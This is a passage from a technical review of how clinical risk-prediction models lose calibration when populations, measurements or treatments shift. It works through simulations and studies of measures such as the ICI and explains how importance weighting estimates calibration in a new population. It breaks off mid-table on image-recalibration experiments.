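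Suppose the true value of a predictor has a standard normal distribution and is measured in the source data with an error whose standard deviation is 0.5. A reading of 2 then implies a true value of 1.6 on average. If the error in the target data has a standard deviation of 2, the same reading implies a true value of only 0.4 on average. A model fitted to the source data predicts the same risk for a patient with this reading in either setting, so if risk rises with the true value, it overestimates the risk in the target.

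Luijken and colleagues simulated changes in measurement error with 2,000 patients for development, 2,000 for validation and one predictor. When the validation measurements were noisier, the median calibration slope fell to between 0.25 and 0.43. At a slope of 0.25, a predicted risk of 0.88 corresponds to an actual risk of about 0.62. Luijken's doctoral thesis, *The impact of epidemiologic methods on findings in studies of causal effects* (2022), reports that with more precise measurements at validation, the slope rose to between 2.16 and 3.16, so the predictions were not nearly extreme enough, while the AUC improved from 0.66 to between 0.68 and 0.78. A hospital that bought better equipment and checked only discrimination would think the model had improved. An instrument that reads too high by a constant amount barely changes the slope but makes the average prediction too high.

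Differences in record-keeping have the same effect as differences in instruments. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes a prostate cancer model developed in a screening trial that asked every participant about family history. In ordinary clinical records, doctors tend to note a family history only if it is striking, such as an aggressive cancer in a close relative. A "yes" in the records therefore indicates a higher risk than a "yes" in the trial, and the model underestimated risk.

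The link between covariates and outcome can still change after a successful external validation, because the validation study may measure predictors more carefully than a clinic will. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, use a model of the six-year risk of type 2 diabetes, tested on 15,464 people in a medical examination program. Its AUC was 0.89, but the ratio of observed to expected cases was only 0.47. Updating the baseline risk raised the ratio to 1.02. That result is for body mass index measured at a medical examination, and a clinic may well use the height and weight that patients report. Luijken and colleagues recommend finding out from the literature how large such differences are and simulating their effect before anyone uses the model.

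### Changed treatment, and whether to recalibrate at once

New treatments are probably the most familiar reason for a change in the true risk. Swaminathan and colleagues collected published cases in which researchers had investigated why a model was miscalibrated. A model of seven-year cardiometabolic risk, built on data from 1989 to 2005, overestimated risk in an Australian cohort followed from 2004 to 2012, when more people took statins and blood pressure drugs. A model of delirium in intensive care overestimated risk in a multinational study, possibly because sedation and admission policies differed.

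The usual response to miscalibration on new data is to adjust the model until it fits. Swaminathan and colleagues call this reflexive recalibration if nobody has first asked why the model was wrong. They imagine a model of cancer recurrence from Hospital A that is miscalibrated in Hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists evaluate tumors differently, and is then recalibrated on B's data. Most other hospitals should use the recalibrated model if B's method is the common one, and the original if B is the outlier. If B is about to adopt A's method, the original will soon be better even in B.

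The Australian cohort shows how hard the advice is to follow. Besides the change in treatment, the cohort defined cardiovascular disease differently from the development data. If treatment explains the overestimate, the recalibrated model suits other places with modern treatment, but if the definition explains it, the model suits only studies that share that definition. The validation data alone can't determine which explanation is right, and most of the explanations that Swaminathan and colleagues list were proposed after the fact and are plausible but untested. They acknowledge that a full investigation takes expertise and data that may be unavailable, and they don't oppose recalibration itself. A hospital whose predictions are twice as high as they should be probably shouldn't wait to fully understand the cause before correcting them, but it should be cautious about passing the corrected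 model on to others.

The cause of miscalibration also determines whether a simple correction can work. Two dementia models underestimated risk for low-risk people and overestimated it for high-risk people, and refitting the intercept didn't fix this. The suggested reason is that the developers had used a younger cohort, and the associations of dementia with body mass index and cholesterol vary with age, so several coefficients would need correcting too.

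### A model that changes the outcomes it predicts

Deploying a model can itself change which patients doctors treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) studies a model with one yes-or-no covariate. Before deployment, doctors treated either everybody or nobody. Afterward, they treat only patients whose prediction exceeds a threshold. The covariate's distribution stays the same. By Theorem 10, a model calibrated on the historical data is still calibrated after deployment if and only if, for each kind of patient, either the treatment hasn't changed or the treatment has no effect. In this setting, a model that stays perfectly calibrated after deployment therefore hasn't improved outcomes for either kind of patient.

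Suppose that, without treatment, half the patients have a risk of 0.40 and half a risk of 0.10, and the model predicts both correctly. Doctors then start treating everyone with a predicted risk above 0.25, and the drug halves the first group's risk to 0.20. The model still predicts 0.40 for that group, so the ICI rises from 0 to 0.10, entirely because the drug works. If the hospital then recalibrates the model, it will predict 0.20 for these patients, which is below the threshold, so doctors will stop treating them and their risk will return to 0.40.

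Miscalibration after deployment can also be a sign of harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a center that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. The center builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumor's growth rate, then gives radiotherapy only to patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it was helping, and they die sooner. The gap in survival between the groups widens, so the model's discrimination is as good as before or better. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a similar hypothetical case, in which doctors withhold a machine that oxygenates the blood from patients with a predicted survival below 10%. Excluding stem-cell transplant patients lowers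 their survival, and nobody notices if the machine later improves enough to be worth using for them.

In the setting of Theorem 10, observed risk minus predicted risk equals the effect of the change in treatment, as long as nothing else has changed. Fewer deaths than predicted mean benefit, and more mean harm. The ICI uses the absolute difference, so it would be 0.10 in the example whether the treatment had lowered or raised the first group's risk by 0.20. In practice other things do change, so van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that before-and-after comparisons can be biased. They recommend a trial that randomizes caregivers to have the model or not, and models that predict the outcome under a stated treatment instead of under whatever treatment doctors chose.

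### Why covariates alone can't reveal the change

Suppose 80% of people with a disease have a certain symptom, and so do 20% of people without it. In the source, 20% of patients have the disease, 32% have the symptom, and the true risk is 0.50 with the symptom and 0.06 without it. A model predicts exactly that. In the target nobody has diagnosed the patients yet, but 50% of them have the symptom. Two explanations fit these data perfectly:

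| | If it is a covariate shift | If it is a label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with the symptom | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Risk without the symptom | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Prevalence in the target | 28% | 50% |
| ICI of the unchanged model | 0 | 0.22 |

More source data or more target covariates of the same kind cannot distinguish between the two columns. Choosing between them requires information from outside the data. Here, the fact that a disease causes its symptom favors the right-hand column. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a statistical description of a shift can leave its causal origin ambiguous.

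If the link between covariates and outcome can change in any way, the covariates alone cannot show whether the model is calibrated in the target. Suppose 32% of target patients have the symptom, as in the source. The source outcomes and target covariates still don't restrict p_T(x), which can be any number from 0 to 1 for each kind of patient, so the model's mean pointwise error in the target could be anywhere from 0 to 0.80. Narrowing that range requires observing outcomes in the target or assuming something about how the risk can change.

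### A change that the ICI misses

Even when outcomes are observed in the target, the ICI can miss a change in the link between covariates and outcome. Suppose a model predicts 0.2 for a group of patients who all have a true risk of 0.2 in the source. In the target, a new drug lowers the risk of half the group to 0.1 and raises that of the other half to 0.3. The group's outcome rate is still 20%, so the ICI is 0, but the mean pointwise error has risen from 0 to 0.1.

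Here the source model was perfect and the shift introduced errors that cancel out, whereas the constant model under covariate shift had errors from the start, which a new mix of patients exposed. No measure that uses only predictions and outcomes can detect the new errors. The number of people with each prediction and their outcome rate haven't changed, so the calibration curve, AUC, Brier score and net benefit are the same as before. The change still matters for a patient whose risk is now 0.3 and who needs treatment above 0.25. Van Amsterdam's rule implies otherwise, because calibration and discrimination are both stable. The only way to find the change is to draw calibration curves for subgroups, which works only if the data record something that distinguishes the two halves.

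### Calibration in several populations at once

With outcomes from several populations, developers can look for predictions that correspond to the same observed risk in each one. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, give the example of patients with a predicted risk of 0.9, of whom 85% are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. The model is probably relying on something whose link with the disease varies between hospitals, such as the marks that technicians put on X-rays.

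Wald and colleagues call a model invariant if people with the same prediction have the same outcome rate in every population studied. A model calibrated in each population is invariant, and a single function can recalibrate any invariant model in every population without increasing its mean squared error in any of them. As with multicalibration, the calibration guarantee extends to any mixture of the populations, but here it does so even if their true risks differ.

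Extending the guarantee beyond blends of the original populations requires stronger assumptions. Suppose the covariates are normally distributed within each outcome group, the model is linear before its final transformation into a probability, and some predictors are unstable, meaning that their distribution within the outcome groups varies between populations. If the model is calibrated in more than twice as many populations as there are unstable predictors, and the populations are varied enough, it must give every unstable predictor a coefficient of zero. It is then calibrated in all other populations of this type. With ten unstable predictors, this requires at least 21 populations, such as hospitals. In the paper's experiments on real data, choosing or training models for calibration in several places also improved performance in new ones, although the theorem's assumptions didn't strictly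 hold.

But the theorem assumes that there are no hidden variables and that the population doesn't act directly on the outcome. It also assumes that the outcome has the same prevalence in every population, which excludes label shift. This exclusion is necessary because label shift multiplies the odds at every predicted risk by the same factor r. A model that doesn't use the hospital as an input therefore can't be calibrated in two hospitals with different prevalences, unless it predicts only 0 and 1.

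Wu and colleagues reach the same limit through multicalibration. When the weights depend on the outcome as well as the covariates, the class of weights must include the joint density ratio, P_T(x,y)/P_S(x,y), for every target of interest. A model that is multicalibrated for these weights is calibrated in each target, but such a model may not exist. One always exists when the weights depend on covariates alone, because the true risk qualifies. If the outcome itself is one of the weights, the model must predict every outcome with certainty, and the weights for a label shift impose the same requirement.

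When a suitable model does exist, Wu and colleagues bound how much later recalibration could improve it. If the squared multicalibration error is at most α, no function applied to the predictions can lower the mean squared error in any of the targets by more than 2√α, which is 0.01 for α = 0.000025. The bound does not limit how wrong the predictions are for individual patients. For example, the group that split into risks of 0.1 and 0.3 satisfies it with α = 0.

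## Simulations in which the true risk is known

In a simulation, researchers choose the formula for p(x) and draw the outcomes from it, so they can see that a group's risks have split into 0.1 and 0.3, which a hospital can't. The mean pointwise error is then a simple average. Ebrahim computes it alongside a "true ICI", for which he smooths the true risks, rather than the noisy outcomes, against the predictions. A simulation can also change the covariates, the prevalence or the outcome model while everything else stays fixed, which rarely happens between real hospitals.

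### A prognostic and a diagnostic model in three settings

Van Amsterdam simulated one model of each causal type in a screening program, a general practice and a hospital. For the prognostic model, he drew each person's true risk from a Beta distribution, which takes values between 0 and 1. Beta(a, b) has mean a/(a+b) and, for a given mean, gets narrower as a+b grows. He used Beta(2,20) for screening, Beta(5,10) for general practice and Beta(10,20) for the hospital. The single covariate x is the log-odds of the true risk, so people with the same x have the same risk in all three settings, and only the distribution of x shifts (a pure covariate shift).

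For the diagnostic model, the simulation first assigns disease status, with a prevalence of 0.2 in screening, 1/3 in general practice and 0.5 in the hospital. It then draws the covariate from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 in people with the disease and 0 in people without it. Only the prevalence differs between settings, so this is a pure label shift.

He trained each model in each setting and tested it in all three, which gives 18 results. He plots them without printing the numbers, but the formulas determine what a model that has learned the source risk exactly would score:

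| | Tested in screening | Tested in general practice | Tested in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prognostic model, AUC | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Prognostic model, mean pointwise error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagnostic model, AUC | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Diagnostic model trained in screening, mean pointwise error | 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Diagnostic model trained in general practice, mean pointwise error | 0.11 | 0 | 0.13 |
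| Diagnostic model trained in hospital, mean pointwise error | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0 |

His plots also show the prognostic model staying calibrated while its AUC changes, and the diagnostic model keeping its AUC while its calibration changes. In both models, each prediction corresponds to a single value of x, so the ICI equals the mean pointwise error throughout.

For the prognostic model, the risk distributions in general practice and the hospital, Beta(5,10) and Beta(10,20), both have a mean of 1/3, although Van Amsterdam describes outcome risk as increasing across the three settings. The hospital patients differ only in having more similar risks. This makes them harder to rank, which is the only reason the AUC falls from 0.65 to 0.61.

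Screening and hospital patients overlap little in risk. Only about 0.2% of screening patients have a risk above 1/3, compared with nearly half of hospital patients. A prognostic model trained on screening patients therefore has to extrapolate to most hospital patients, and it succeeds because a logistic regression on x has exactly the right form.

Even if a model has the right form, a small sampling error in its slope has a larger effect when the model is applied to higher-risk patients. With 1,000 screening patients, the standard error of the fitted slope is about 0.17, so a fitted slope of 1.2 would not be unusual when the true slope is 1. Such a model would be about right for patients with a risk near 0.11, where the screening data are most informative, but would predict 0.40 for hospital patients whose risk is 0.33.

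Ebrahim simulated how often a realistic sample produces a nearly correct model, before any shift. He called a model weakly calibrated if its average predicted risk was within 0.01 of the true average and its calibration intercept and slope were each within 0.1 of their ideal values. With 3,000 development patients and an outcome rate of 10%, about three-quarters of samples gave a weakly calibrated logistic regression. With an outcome rate of 3%, for which he tightened the limit on average risk, half or fewer did. Developers with a few thousand patients therefore often don't reach the ideal case in the theorem, where the model is right at every covariate value.

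### The ICI in a simulated dementia study

Few simulations report the ICI itself under shift. Fehr, Piccininni and colleagues (2023) did so in *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment*. They started with data from 1,737 participants in an Alzheimer's study, aged 55 to 90, of whom 70% had cognitive impairment. Using the medical literature, they drew a diagram of which variables cause which, then used the participants' data to estimate equations that generate each variable from its causes. With these equations they could produce any number of artificial patients.

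They then changed one thing at a time to create four new populations. Two were younger, with mean ages of 65 and 35 instead of 73. In another, the gene variant APOE ε4, which raises the risk of Alzheimer's, was much rarer. In the last, they changed the equation for tau, a protein in the spinal fluid. They simulated 10,000 people for each dataset and repeated the whole procedure 10,000 times.

The models predicted impairment from its direct causes, from its consequences (brain volumes, a brain scan and a memory test) or from all the variables. In the population with a mean age of 35, the median ICI of a logistic regression rose by 0.009 using causes, by 0.031 using all the variables and by 0.300 using consequences. In the population with altered tau, it didn't rise using causes and rose by 0.014 using all the variables. For the gene variant, the model based on consequences did only 0.008 worse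 than the one based on causes.

Label shift can't explain the rise of 0.300, because prevalence fell only from 70.0% to 68.3%, which wouldn't change any risk by more than about 0.02. The likely reason is that age affects brain volumes and test scores in ways that don't involve impairment, so a given scan implies a different risk in a 35-year-old. This is van Amsterdam's case in which covariate and outcome share a cause, and neither of his guarantees applies to it.

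In the population with altered tau, the logistic regression based on consequences lost calibration while its AUC rose by 0.03, so the AUC did not reveal the problem.

Fehr and colleagues also tried a model with only age, sex and the gene variant, which stayed calibrated under every change except the one to tau. That change raised the prevalence to 82.3% but left the distribution of the three covariates the same, so the average prediction of a logistic regression must have stayed near 70%. By the lower bound on the ICI, this model's ICI was at least about 0.12. For the model that included tau, the same change was a covariate shift that did not harm calibration.

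The size of the age result is somewhat doubtful. In the population with a mean age of 35, only about 2% of people are over 55, so it barely overlaps with the source population. The logistic regression extrapolated well because the equations that generated the outcomes are linear and the researchers assumed that they hold at every age. Two tree-based methods, which can't extend a trend beyond their data, lost calibration even when they used only causes as predictors. The simulated young population is also strange, with 68% cognitively impaired and 46.5% having a history of alcohol abuse. Fehr and colleagues acknowledge that the equations probably misjudge the effect of age, because their data contained only older people.

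They also note that predicting from causes makes the change in calibration smaller, but a model based on consequences could still have the lower ICI in the new population if it started out much better calibrated.

### Adding data from a related population

Developers often have a few patients from the target population and many from somewhere similar. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated 2,592 versions of this situation, with 200 runs of each. In the target, about 10% of people have the outcome. The related population differed in one or more ways:

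- Case-mix shift: some covariates had a different mean or spread. The mean of the main covariate moved by 0.8 or by 4 standard deviations.
- Event-rate shift: they raised the intercept of the outcome model, which doubled the outcome rate to about 20%.
- Association shift: some covariates had a stronger effect. The main one had a coefficient of 0.9 instead of 0.5.

This report counts both event-rate shifts and association shifts as changes in the outcome model. The researchers also left one real predictor out of every model, as would happen in practice. They tested each model on 100,000 people from the target population. They reported the calibration slope and calibration-in-the-large (0 when the average prediction is right), but not the ICI.

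All the methods used some target outcomes, so the study shows how well developers can adapt to a shift and not what happens to an unchanged model. Calibration-in-the-large was close to 0 on average for every method and every shift, because each method set its intercept using target patients. The slope separated them. With all three shifts present at once and three-quarters of the data coming from the related population, the results were:

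| Method | Median calibration slope | Range of the middle 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Use target patients only | 0.73 | 0.54 to 0.95 |
| Fit on everyone, then refit the intercept on the target | 0.75 | 0.67 to 0.83 |
| Fit on everyone, then refit intercept and slope on the target | 0.95 | 0.72 to 1.24 |
| Fit on everyone, giving related patients more weight if they resemble the target | 0.81 | 0.69 to 0.93 |

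Refitting the intercept corrects an event-rate shift but not an association shift. The model learned too strong an effect for the main covariate from the related patients' data, and moving all the predictions up or down doesn't change that effect. When only the association shifted, the median calibration slope after refitting the intercept was 0.81.

A mild case-mix shift made little difference to any method, as expected when the true risk at each covariate value is the same. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues explain why case-mix shift can still matter in an earlier paper, *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* (2025). With unlimited data and some overlap between populations, a developer would recover the correct model whatever the case-mix. With limited data, a model is most accurate for the kinds of patients most common in its development data, who may not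 be the most common in the target population. Weighting is meant to correct this, but it also needs overlap. When the mean had moved by 4 standard deviations, the method gave every related patient a weight of zero, which made it equivalent to using only target patients.

In the table, the model built on target patients alone had a median slope of 0.87 with no shift and 0.73 with all three kinds of shift, although it never saw the related patients and the target population was the same both times. The slope probably fell because the sample was smaller. The researchers set the sample size with a formula that depends on how predictable the outcome is in the two populations combined, and stronger effects and a higher outcome rate lead to a smaller sample. This doesn't affect comparisons between methods within one scenario, but a drop from one scenario to another can be partly due to having fewer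 patients.

Elayan and colleagues recommend the weighting method because it performed consistently and developers seldom know which shift they face. They warn that refitting both intercept and slope gives variable results. But in the hardest scenario, refitting both did better than weighting despite this variability. If the runs are roughly normally distributed, the slope was typically about 0.14 away from 1 after refitting both and about 0.20 away with weighting. Weighting by covariates corrects for case-mix but can't correct a changed association between predictors and outcome. A developer who suspects such a change and has enough outcome data from the target population probably does better to refit the slope.

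### Should a calibration measure follow the population?

*All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* examines whether a measure of calibration should change under covariate shift at all. For the model that makes the effect of x five times too strong, the researchers simulated 1,000 people at each position of the covariate distribution and estimated three measures. The expected calibration error and an older measure changed considerably as the covariate distribution shifted. Their own measure, the conditional kernel calibration error (CKCE), stayed constant apart from random scatter. They consider this an advantage because neither the model nor the relation between prediction and outcome had changed.

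A small example shows how the CKCE manages it. Suppose a model predicts 0.3 for one group and 0.6 for another, and the true risk is 0.5 in both. In its simplest form, the CKCE squares the gap for each possible prediction and adds up the squares, counting each twice (once for having the outcome and once for not having it): 2 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.1² = 0.10. The number of people in each group doesn't enter. If a share p of people belong to the first group, the ICI is

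0.2p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.1p,

so it depends on who is in the population. (The paper's own formula for the expected calibration error swaps the two weights, so it falls with p when it should rise.)

The researchers argue that this dependence can be unfair. For example, if the groups are men and women and the outcome is whether a job applicant would be a good hire, a company can change the model's measured calibration by changing whom it interviews. If the first group's share of the interviews fell from 80% to 20%, the ICI would fall from 0.18 to 0.12, even though every prediction would be as wrong as before. The researchers also argue that the CKCE is better at ranking models in practice. When they compared four image classifiers on random samples of 500 images, the CKCE put all four in the right order in 700 of 1,000 trials, while the older kernel measure did so only about half the time.

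The argument for the ICI is that it measures calibration in the population where the model is used. An employer who mostly interviews the first group gets worse predictions, on average, than one who mostly interviews the second, and the ICI gives the average miscalibration for each in units of risk. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* starts from the same view, that a model's calibration depends partly on where people use it.

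The CKCE can also change under covariate shift. The researchers expect the outcome rate at each prediction to stay the same after the shift, and in their simulation it does, because each prediction belongs to a single value of x. For the constant model, whose outcome rate rose from 0.20 to 0.26 under a covariate shift, the CKCE would rise from 0 to 2 × 0.06² = 0.0072. Any measure that compares predictions with outcome rates must change in this case.

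The ICI therefore seems the better default for risk models. The fairness worry is real, but reporting the ICI for each group addresses it more directly than a new measure does. In the hiring example, the two groups' ICIs would be 0.2 and 0.1 for any mix of applicants. Researchers who want a measure that doesn't depend on the distribution of predictions can already use the standardized ICI, which keeps the units of risk.

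### How far to trust the scenarios

The results above all depend on which scenarios the researchers chose to simulate. Ebrahim tested how much this choice can matter in a study of whether three neural networks pretrained on simulated tables are better calibrated than logistic regression. Besides 48 planned scenarios, he drew 1,000 designs at random, varying the outcome rate, sample size, number of predictors and other settings. Predictions from the random designs agreed with only 12 to 15 of the planned scenarios, depending on the network, so by a rule he had set in advance, the planned scenarios did not generalize. Some of the disagreement may come from the statistical model he used to compare the two sets, but after he improved it, agreement still reached only 26 to 29 scenarios.

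Artificial covariates may also be more regular than real ones. Ebrahim took the records of real patients, assigned each a risk from a known formula, and tested models on patients from other regions or hospitals, or from a held-out set. This is close to a covariate shift with a known true risk. In data on injured patients, logistic regression developed on 3,000 people had a median calibration slope of 0.81 to 0.83, compared with 0.98 to 0.99 in the artificial data. The formula included a nonlinear effect and an interaction that the regression left out, so the design can't show how much of the drop in slope is due to the change of hospitals.

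A simulation also can't show how large shifts are in practice. Elayan and colleagues let the outcome rate differ between 10% and 20%. In one of Ebrahim's real datasets, a stroke trial, 80% of British patients had died or were dependent after six months, compared with 55% of patients in other countries. Models developed on the British patients had an ICI of 0.20 to 0.22 in the patients from other countries. In another of the real datasets, the death rate from sepsis was 4.9% in one group of admissions and 19% in the other, and the ICI was 0.12 to 0.14.

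Real data are also needed to test whether diagnostic models undergo label shift and prognostic models covariate shift, as van Amsterdam's simulation assumes. In 1,170 published validations of cardiovascular models, he found that the relative change in AUC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. His theory predicts more variation for prognostic models, but only 16 of the validations, covering 11 models, were of diagnostic models.

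## Estimating calibration in a new population before outcomes are known

A hospital considering a model of ten-year risk can calculate predictions for its own patients now, but must wait ten years for their outcomes. Under covariate shift, where the true risk at each covariate value is the same in the source and target populations, it can estimate the ICI without waiting, as long as the populations overlap. The covariance rule expresses the target's calibration curve as an average over source people, weighted by the density ratio w(x), so source outcomes and target covariates are enough.

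### Reweighting the source

The estimate takes five steps:

1. Pool the covariates of n_S source people and n_T target people, and train a classifier to tell which population each person comes from. Let h(x) be its predicted probability that a person with covariates x belongs to the target.
2. Give each source person the weight w(x) = (n_S/n_T) · h(x)/(1 − h(x)). This is the odds of belonging to the target, corrected for the sizes of the two samples.
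3. Fit a calibration curve to the source outcomes, counting each person w(x) times.
4. For each target person, take the absolute difference between the predicted risk and the height of this curve at that risk. The average of these differences is the estimated ICI.
5. For an interval, resample the source people and the target people separately and repeat all the steps, including the classifier, because the weights are estimates too.

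Take the constant model that predicts 0.2 for everybody. The source sample has 500 people with a true risk of 0.1, of whom 50 had the outcome, and 500 with a true risk of 0.3, of whom 150 did. The hospital has covariates for 1,000 of its own patients, 200 in the low-risk group and 800 in the high-risk group. The odds of belonging to the target are 200/500 = 0.4 in the low-risk group and 800/500 = 1.6 in the high-risk group. The samples are the same size, so these odds are the weights. The weighted outcome rate is

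(0.4 × 50 + 1.6 × 150) / (0.4 × 500 + 1.6 × 500) = 260/1,000 = 0.26.

The estimated ICI is |0.20 − 0.26| = 0.06, which is the true ICI in the target.

Statisticians call this importance weighting, or inverse-odds weighting, and mostly use it for measures that average a loss over individuals. Steingrimsson and colleagues estimate the mean squared error in a target population this way, and *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) covers loss-based measures more generally. The ICI depends on the outcome rate among people with the same prediction, so the analyst has to fit a curve first. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to estimating the ICI this way. It fits the same weighted curve, and the calibration error in its theory is the ICI under another name,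 but it uses the curve to estimate accuracy and similar measures. The five steps therefore apply importance weighting to the definition of the ICI, and how well they estimate the ICI still needs to be studied.

The classifier can use covariates that the risk model leaves out. In the earlier example, the model left out smoking, and its prediction of 0.15 became too low when the share of smokers rose from 25% to 60%. If both hospitals record smoking, the classifier can include it, which gives smokers a weight of 2.4 and non-smokers a weight of 0.53. The weighted outcome rate is then 0.22, so the estimated ICI is 0.07, which is correct. The method now assumes only that the true risk is unchanged among people with the same values of all the covariates in the classifier. This assumption is more plausible when the classifier includes more of the relevant covariates.

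An analyst can also estimate the target's calibration curve without weights by modeling the outcome. In the two-group example, the analyst estimates a risk of 0.1 for one group and 0.3 for the other from the source data, then averages over the target patients: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.26. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) combines weighting with outcome modeling. Its estimator first calculates the performance measure from the weighted source outcomes. It then calculates the same measure from predicted outcomes, once for the target and once for the weighted source, and adds a multiple of the difference (target minus source) to the first result. This corrects for chance imbalances that remain after weighting.

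The methods above require covariates for individual target patients, which a hospital may be unable to share. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* uses only summary information about the target cohort to choose among existing models. In its comparisons, the model trained on the most similar cohort also had the best calibration in the target. Ranking models by cohort similarity helps to choose one, but it doesn't estimate the ICI.

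### Effective sample size

Weighting makes an estimate less precise, because a few people with large weights can dominate it. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw².

In the two-group example, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (500 × 0.4² + 500 × 1.6²) = 1,000,000/1,360, or about 735, so the 1,000 weighted source patients give about as much precision as 735 equally weighted patients. The standard error of the weighted outcome rate is about 0.017, so a 95% interval for the ICI runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.09. By the folding formula, noise of this size would produce an average ICI estimate of about 0.013 even if the model had no true calibration gap. The bias correction for the ICI is therefore at least as important here as in an ordinary validation study.

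The loss is much greater if the populations differ more. In the earlier example of a small group with a density ratio of 8, the weight is 8 for 50 of every 1,000 source patients and 0.63 for the other 950, so the effective sample size is 279. If the group's true risk is 0.2, about 10 of the 50 have the outcome, and three more outcomes by chance would raise the weighted outcome rate of the whole sample by 0.024.

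For a large sample, the effective share is about 1/E_S[w(X)²]. If W is the largest weight, w² is never more than W · w. The weights average 1, so the average of w² is at most W and the effective share is at least 1/W. A source sample of 10,000 with no weight above 8 therefore has an effective size of at least about 1,250 patients. This lower bound does not apply if the weights are unbounded. When the source density is 2x and the target is uniform, as in an earlier example, the average of w² is infinite, so the effective share shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* bounds the variance of a weighted loss, and in its simplest form the bound depends on the same average of w².

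Large weights are also the hardest to estimate. *Stabilized Inverse Probability Weighting via Isotonic Calibration* (2024), a paper on treatment effects, points out that even a well-calibrated classifier can give poor weights where overlap is limited. If the classifier gives some patients a 2% probability of belonging to the source when the correct figure is 1%, the error is only one percentage point, but with samples of equal size the weight is 49 instead of 99. Park and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the weights is at most (1+W)⁴ times that of the classifier's probabilities. This factor is 81 when W is 2 and 6,561 when W is 8.

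Capping the weights is a common remedy that reduces variance but adds bias. With a cap of 1 in the two-group example, the effective sample size rises from 735 to 845, but the weighted outcome rate falls to 170/700 = 0.243 and the estimated ICI falls to 0.043. The cap pulls the estimate toward the ICI in the source, which is 0. An analyst should therefore report the estimate for several caps, because a low estimate may only reflect a strict cap.

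### Patients with no counterpart in the source

Weighting can't make up for patients who are absent from the source. In the earlier example, 10% of target patients are over 80, the source has no patients that old, and the model underestimates risk by 0.15 in this group only. The weighted curve comes entirely from younger patients, for whom the model is calibrated, so it lies on the diagonal and the estimated ICI is 0, apart from noise. The true ICI is 0.015.

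The average weight in the source should be close to 1, and a lower value is a warning sign. Here it is about 0.9 because the source covers only 90% of the target. Rescaling the weights to average 1, as some software does, hides this. A smooth classifier such as logistic regression can also hide it by giving 79-year-olds large weights in place of the missing 85-year-olds. The analyst should therefore also use the classifier's scores to check overlap, as described earlier, and report the estimated ICI only for target patients who have counterparts in the source.

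### A guarantee when the weights are known

Gupta and colleagues prove how close a weighted outcome rate comes to the true rate in the target, without any assumption about the shape of the true risk. They sort predictions into B bins with about equal numbers of source people and calculate the weighted outcome rate in each. Suppose the weights are known exactly and all lie between a lower limit L and an upper limit U, with L above zero. Then, with probability at least 1 − α, the error in every bin at once is at most

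c · (U/L)² · √( B ln(6B/α) / 2n ),

where n is the number of source people with outcomes and c is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The sample must also be large enough, with n at least c(U/L)² B ln²(6B/α). If every bin's rate is within ε of the truth, the average absolute gap is also within ε of its true value, so the guarantee extends to a binned version of the ICI. It doesn't cover the smooth curve that the ICI normally uses.

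The factor (U/L)² is pessimistic. In the two-group example, U/L is 4, so the bound is 16 times as large as it would be without a shift. A hospital relying on the bound would need 256 times as many source patients for the same precision, while the effective sample size implies that about 1.4 times as many would be enough.

The lower limit rules out source populations that include kinds of patients who never occur in the target. If the target is a diabetes clinic, every source patient without diabetes has a weight of zero. The easy solution is to drop those patients before applying the theorem.

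In practice nobody knows the weights. Gupta and colleagues show that weights estimated from covariates also work in the limit if the largest error in any weight goes to zero as the samples grow. They don't say how fast this happens, so a hospital can't use the result to work out how many patients it needs. They also write that if no method can recover the weights even with infinite data, the weights are probably so irregular that calibration is impossible without further assumptions.

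They tested the method in a simulation with three covariates, spread evenly in the source and concentrated at high values in the target. The weights ran from 0 to 8, so the theorem's lower limit didn't hold. They estimated the weights from 2,000 covariate records from each population and recalibrated a random forest on 7,840 source outcomes, equivalent to about 3,300 unweighted outcomes after weighting. On 28,000 target records, the expected calibration error was 0.023 for the original forest, 0.047 after ordinary recalibration on the source and 0.017 after weighted recalibration. A variant that estimated each bin's share of the two populations separately, instead of dividing by the sum of the weights, had an error of about 0.05. Weighted regression software already divides by the sum of the weights, which is another reason to use it in step 3.

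### Early experiments on images

Most experiments on weighting have measured how well it recalibrates a model, not how accurately it estimates the ICI. They are still informative about the ICI estimate, because a recalibrated model can be well calibrated in the target population only if the weighted calibration curve is close to that population's true curve.

Park and colleagues published one of the first methods in 2020. They trained a classifier to separate source from target images, used it to calculate weights, and recalibrated by temperature scaling, which multiplies all of a model's scores by one number to make its probabilities more or less extreme. They also tried learning features that make the two populations hard to tell apart, to keep the weights small. The table gives the expected calibration error in percent, averaged over 10 runs, for four of their shifts. MNIST and USPS are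 collections of handwritten digits, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and the last row uses images of office objects.

| Source and target | Original model | Recalibrated on source | Recalibrated with weights | New features and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS to MNIST | 42.4 | 36.9 | 7.7 | 10.6 |
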